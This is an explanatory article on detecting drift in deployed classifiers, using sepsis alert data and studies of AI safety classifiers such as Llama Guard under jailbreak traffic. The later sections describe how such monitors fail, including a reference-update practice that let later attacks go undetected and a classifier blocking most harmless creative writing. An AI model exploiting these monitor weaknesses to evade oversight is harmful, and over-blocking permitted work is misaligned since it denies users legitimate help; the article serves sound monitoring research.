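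|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. A hospital that had forecast this share perfectly but multiplied it by the old number of patients would have expected about 2,090 alerts a day, about 1.5 times the actual number.

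Wong and colleagues say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. Cancellations alone could explain only part of it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would raise the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). In the first week after the first case, the share rose while the number of alerts hardly changed, which is consistent with cancellations. But sending patients home can't add alerts, so the extra 410 a day two weeks later must have come from new kinds of patients or from higher scores among the usual kinds.

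These counts come from the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organisations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

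The threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another. Applying the firing rate equation to the published base rates and error rates gives alerts on about 19% of visits at the University of Michigan, but 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. A hospital therefore can't copy its threshold or expected alert rate from another hospital, even if both want to catch the same share of cases.

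### Why an alert rate can rise

The same rise in alerts can come from more true cases or more false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of patients had sepsis before the pandemic and the model caught 60% of them. Since it fired on 9.4% of all patients, it must have fired on 7.3% of those without sepsis. The later rate of 20.5% could mean that 25% of patients now had sepsis, with the model's detection and false positive rates unchanged. It could also mean that 4% still had sepsis but the false positive rate had risen to 18.9%.

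Reviewing the records of 100 random alerts would show which explanation is closer to the truth, because about 73 alerts would be correct under the first and 12 under the second. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study can't distinguish between the two.

A change in patient mix is easier to check because the hospital doesn't need to know who had sepsis. It needs the alert rate for each kind of patient, such as surgical, emergency and COVID-19 patients, before and after the rise. If those rates stayed the same and only the share of each kind changed, the mix explains the rise. The new mix could have brought more sepsis or more false alarms, so the hospital would also need the record review to tell which.

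A change in definition can affect the number of alerts or the number of cases. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold or stops suppressing repeat alerts, the alert count rises even if the patients haven't changed. Running the old and new rules on the same stored records would measure the effect. The 2021 study used the same threshold and daily limit throughout, so changes to these rules can't explain its results.

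Changing the definition of a case leaves the alerts the same but changes the share of them that counts as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version of Epic's model in two emergency departments. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31% involved sepsis, but precision was 7.6% when they counted sepsis within a six-hour window. Precision also depends on the unit of analysis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second version's precision was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. Anyone comparing precision over time should therefore label a sample of alerts under both the old and new definitions.

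Doctors' behaviour can also raise the scores. The model's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so alerts could have increased without patients being sicker if doctors began giving antibiotics to more of them as a precaution. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a drop in the model's success rate from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before doctors suspected sepsis. Recalculating the scores with antibiotic use held at its earlier level would show how much of a rise comes from prescribing.

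### Comparing scores before and after

Record reviews take time, so operators also look for changes in the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of scores. For each possible score, it computes the share of each sample that lies at or below that score. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares.

For example, take ten scores from before a suspected change and ten from after it:

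- before: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60
- after: 0.04, 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70

At a score of 0.15, the shares are 80% and 30%. No other score gives a larger difference, so D = 0.5. For samples of n and m independent scores, D exceeds roughly

1.36 √((n + m)/(nm))

only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. That limit is 0.61 for two samples of ten, so this difference could easily be chance. With 100 scores in each sample, the limit is 0.19 and the same D would be strong evidence of a change. If the monitor fires at 0.8, neither sample contains an alert, so the test can detect a change that the firing rate doesn't reflect.

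The test is much worse at detecting a change in a rare firing rate. Suppose the rate rises from 0.1% to 1% because 0.9% of items move from just below the threshold to just above it. The true difference is then only 0.009, and each sample needs about 46,000 scores before the limit falls that low. Counting alerts needs far fewer items. An operator who raises the alarm at five or more alerts in 1,000 items would raise it 97% of the time at the new rate and 0.4% of the time at the old one.

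With large samples, the test will detect differences too small to matter, since the limit is 0.002 with a million scores on each side. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. When nothing has changed, thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of raising at least one.

### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried the test on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Each time a prompt arrives, the monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. To account for these repeated comparisons, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those values.

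Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules). The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 86.8% of these as valid detections and excluded the rest because the monitor had fired before the change or had also fired on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

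This change was easy to detect because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the test detected the change at least 80% of the time only once that part reached 20% of the traffic. Leong stresses that the experiment measures how well the test detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier that correctly gave every new harmful prompt a high score would still set off the alarm.

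The test also fires when the mix of harmless traffic differs from the reference. Leong imitated production traffic by combining harmless prompts from five sources, including ordinary chats, code and creative writing. For the one classifier tested, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using a representative sample of the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%.

This experiment's traffic had fewer high-scoring prompts than real traffic would, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. An operator can't remove such prompts from real traffic, so the classifier would block most harmless creative writing, which would matter more to users than the false drift alarms.

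### What a conformal guarantee covers

After an alarm, an operator might want to adjust the classifier's thresholds before new labels arrive. Leong tested conformal prediction for this purpose. For each prompt, the method lists the labels ("safe", "unsafe") that it can't rule out, and abstains if the list contains both or neither.

For each of n labelled calibration items, the method first calculates one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a target of 90%, the cutoff is the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these numbers, or the 271st when n = 300. A label stays on a new prompt's list if one minus its probability is at most the cutoff.

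The guarantee requires the new prompt and the calibration items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new prompt's number is then equally likely to have any of the 301 possible ranks, so the probability that it falls within the cutoff is 271/301, just over 90%. The correct label is therefore on the list at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is. This rate is an average over all prompts, so the rate for harmful ones could be much lower.

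Changed traffic breaks exchangeability. Under covariate shift, weighting the calibration items and the new prompt by their true importance weights can restore the guarantee. Leong's version instead estimates the weights, limits them to between 0.1 and 10, and gives every new prompt a weight of 1. The experiment also wasn't a pure covariate shift, because the calibration items were all harmless and the prompts after the change were all labeled "harmful". Leong therefore claims no guarantee for this version and reports only its performance in the experiment.

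The weighting often did badly. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every calibration item got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, yet they gave the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300.

For one set of jailbreaks, compressing each prompt's internal representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised the share of lists containing the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% with Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% with ShieldGemma. But Leong didn't measure how often the method abstained, and the conformal guarantee doesn't limit that rate. If reviewers have to handle every abstention, the operator needs to forecast the abstention rate too.

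### Estimating whether verdicts are still right

A change in scores may be harmless, so two other methods try to detect a rise in wrong verdicts. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve measures of a classifier's confidence, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its top two classes. A logistic regression trained on labelled data turns these measures into an estimated chance that each prediction is correct. The filter then compares the average estimate on new data with the average on the original test data.

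The filter outputs "suitable" only if the data give good evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than an allowed margin. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive", so a sample can't pass just because it is too small to reveal a problem.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells, and online comments classified as toxic or not. In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images and no allowed margin, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. On the comments, 93.3% of its decisions were correct, but those tests used only held-out parts of the original data, not comments from a new source.

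Accuracy is a poor warning signal that a monitor for a rare class has got worse. In the worked example at the start, where one item in a thousand is harmful, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% nearly triples the alerts but lowers accuracy by only two points. If the monitor stopped catching any harmful items, accuracy would fall by about a tenth of a point.

Pouget and colleagues can also guarantee the filter's error rate only if its estimates stay calibrated on the new data. They suggest labelling a small sample of that data to correct the margin. For example, suppose accuracy was 85% on the test data, the filter estimates 80% on the new data, and the allowed drop is ten points. If the labels show a true accuracy of 72%, the estimate is eight points too high, so the allowed drop in the estimate shrinks to two points. The estimated drop is five points, so the classifier fails.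 An operator with those labels already knows that accuracy has fallen, so the correction is useful mainly for later unlabelled batches, and only while the estimate's error stays the same.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) estimates whether a classifier's verdicts are correct from its internal state instead of its confidence. It trains separate probes on passed and blocked items because the only possible error is missed harm in the first group and harmless content in the second. The monitor counts the verdicts in each group that have a low estimated chance of being correct, and raises an alarm if the count stays above its usual level. It can therefore react to missed harm even though missed harm doesn't change the number of blocked items.

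The researchers tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share of items from a new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category's share had reached a median of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the rise began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

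The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, or about 1,200 items later. It raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the new monitor raised 14. The researchers gave both monitors the same allowance for false alarms, so a more sensitive setting might have let the score test detect changes as early as the new monitor. After an alarm, the operator can also label some recent items and retrain the probes to correct the classifier's verdicts. This restored performance to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, using a median of 600 labels.

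Updating the reference sample can hide later changes. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several attacks in a row, they added each one to the reference after repairing the probes. In one sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the reference, and the monitor missed the fifth attack; in another, it missed the fourth. An operator who routinely treats last month's traffic as normal runs the same risk, so an older reference is worth keeping for comparison.

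### When the same items mean something new

Each of these tests calculates a score, a confidence or a summary of the classifier's internal state from the items. The distribution of these values stays the same if the same items keep arriving in the same proportions. So when only the meaning of the items changes (concept shift), the tests raise alarms no more often than before.

Suppose a hospital keeps admitting the same number of patients with fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure, but a virus replaces bacteria as the cause in many of them. Their records look the same, so the sepsis model still produces 100 alerts a week. Before the change, 40 of the patients it flagged each week had bacterial sepsis, and now 20 do. In 2021, Wong and colleagues warned of a related problem. Hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so the procedures might not suit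 COVID-19 patients even if the alerts were accurate.

The hospital could detect the change from laboratory results for one week's alerts, since 20 bacterial cases in 100 alerts gives a 95% interval of 13% to 29%, well below the old 40%. To learn whether patients without alerts now need treatment, the hospital would also have to examine a random sample of them.
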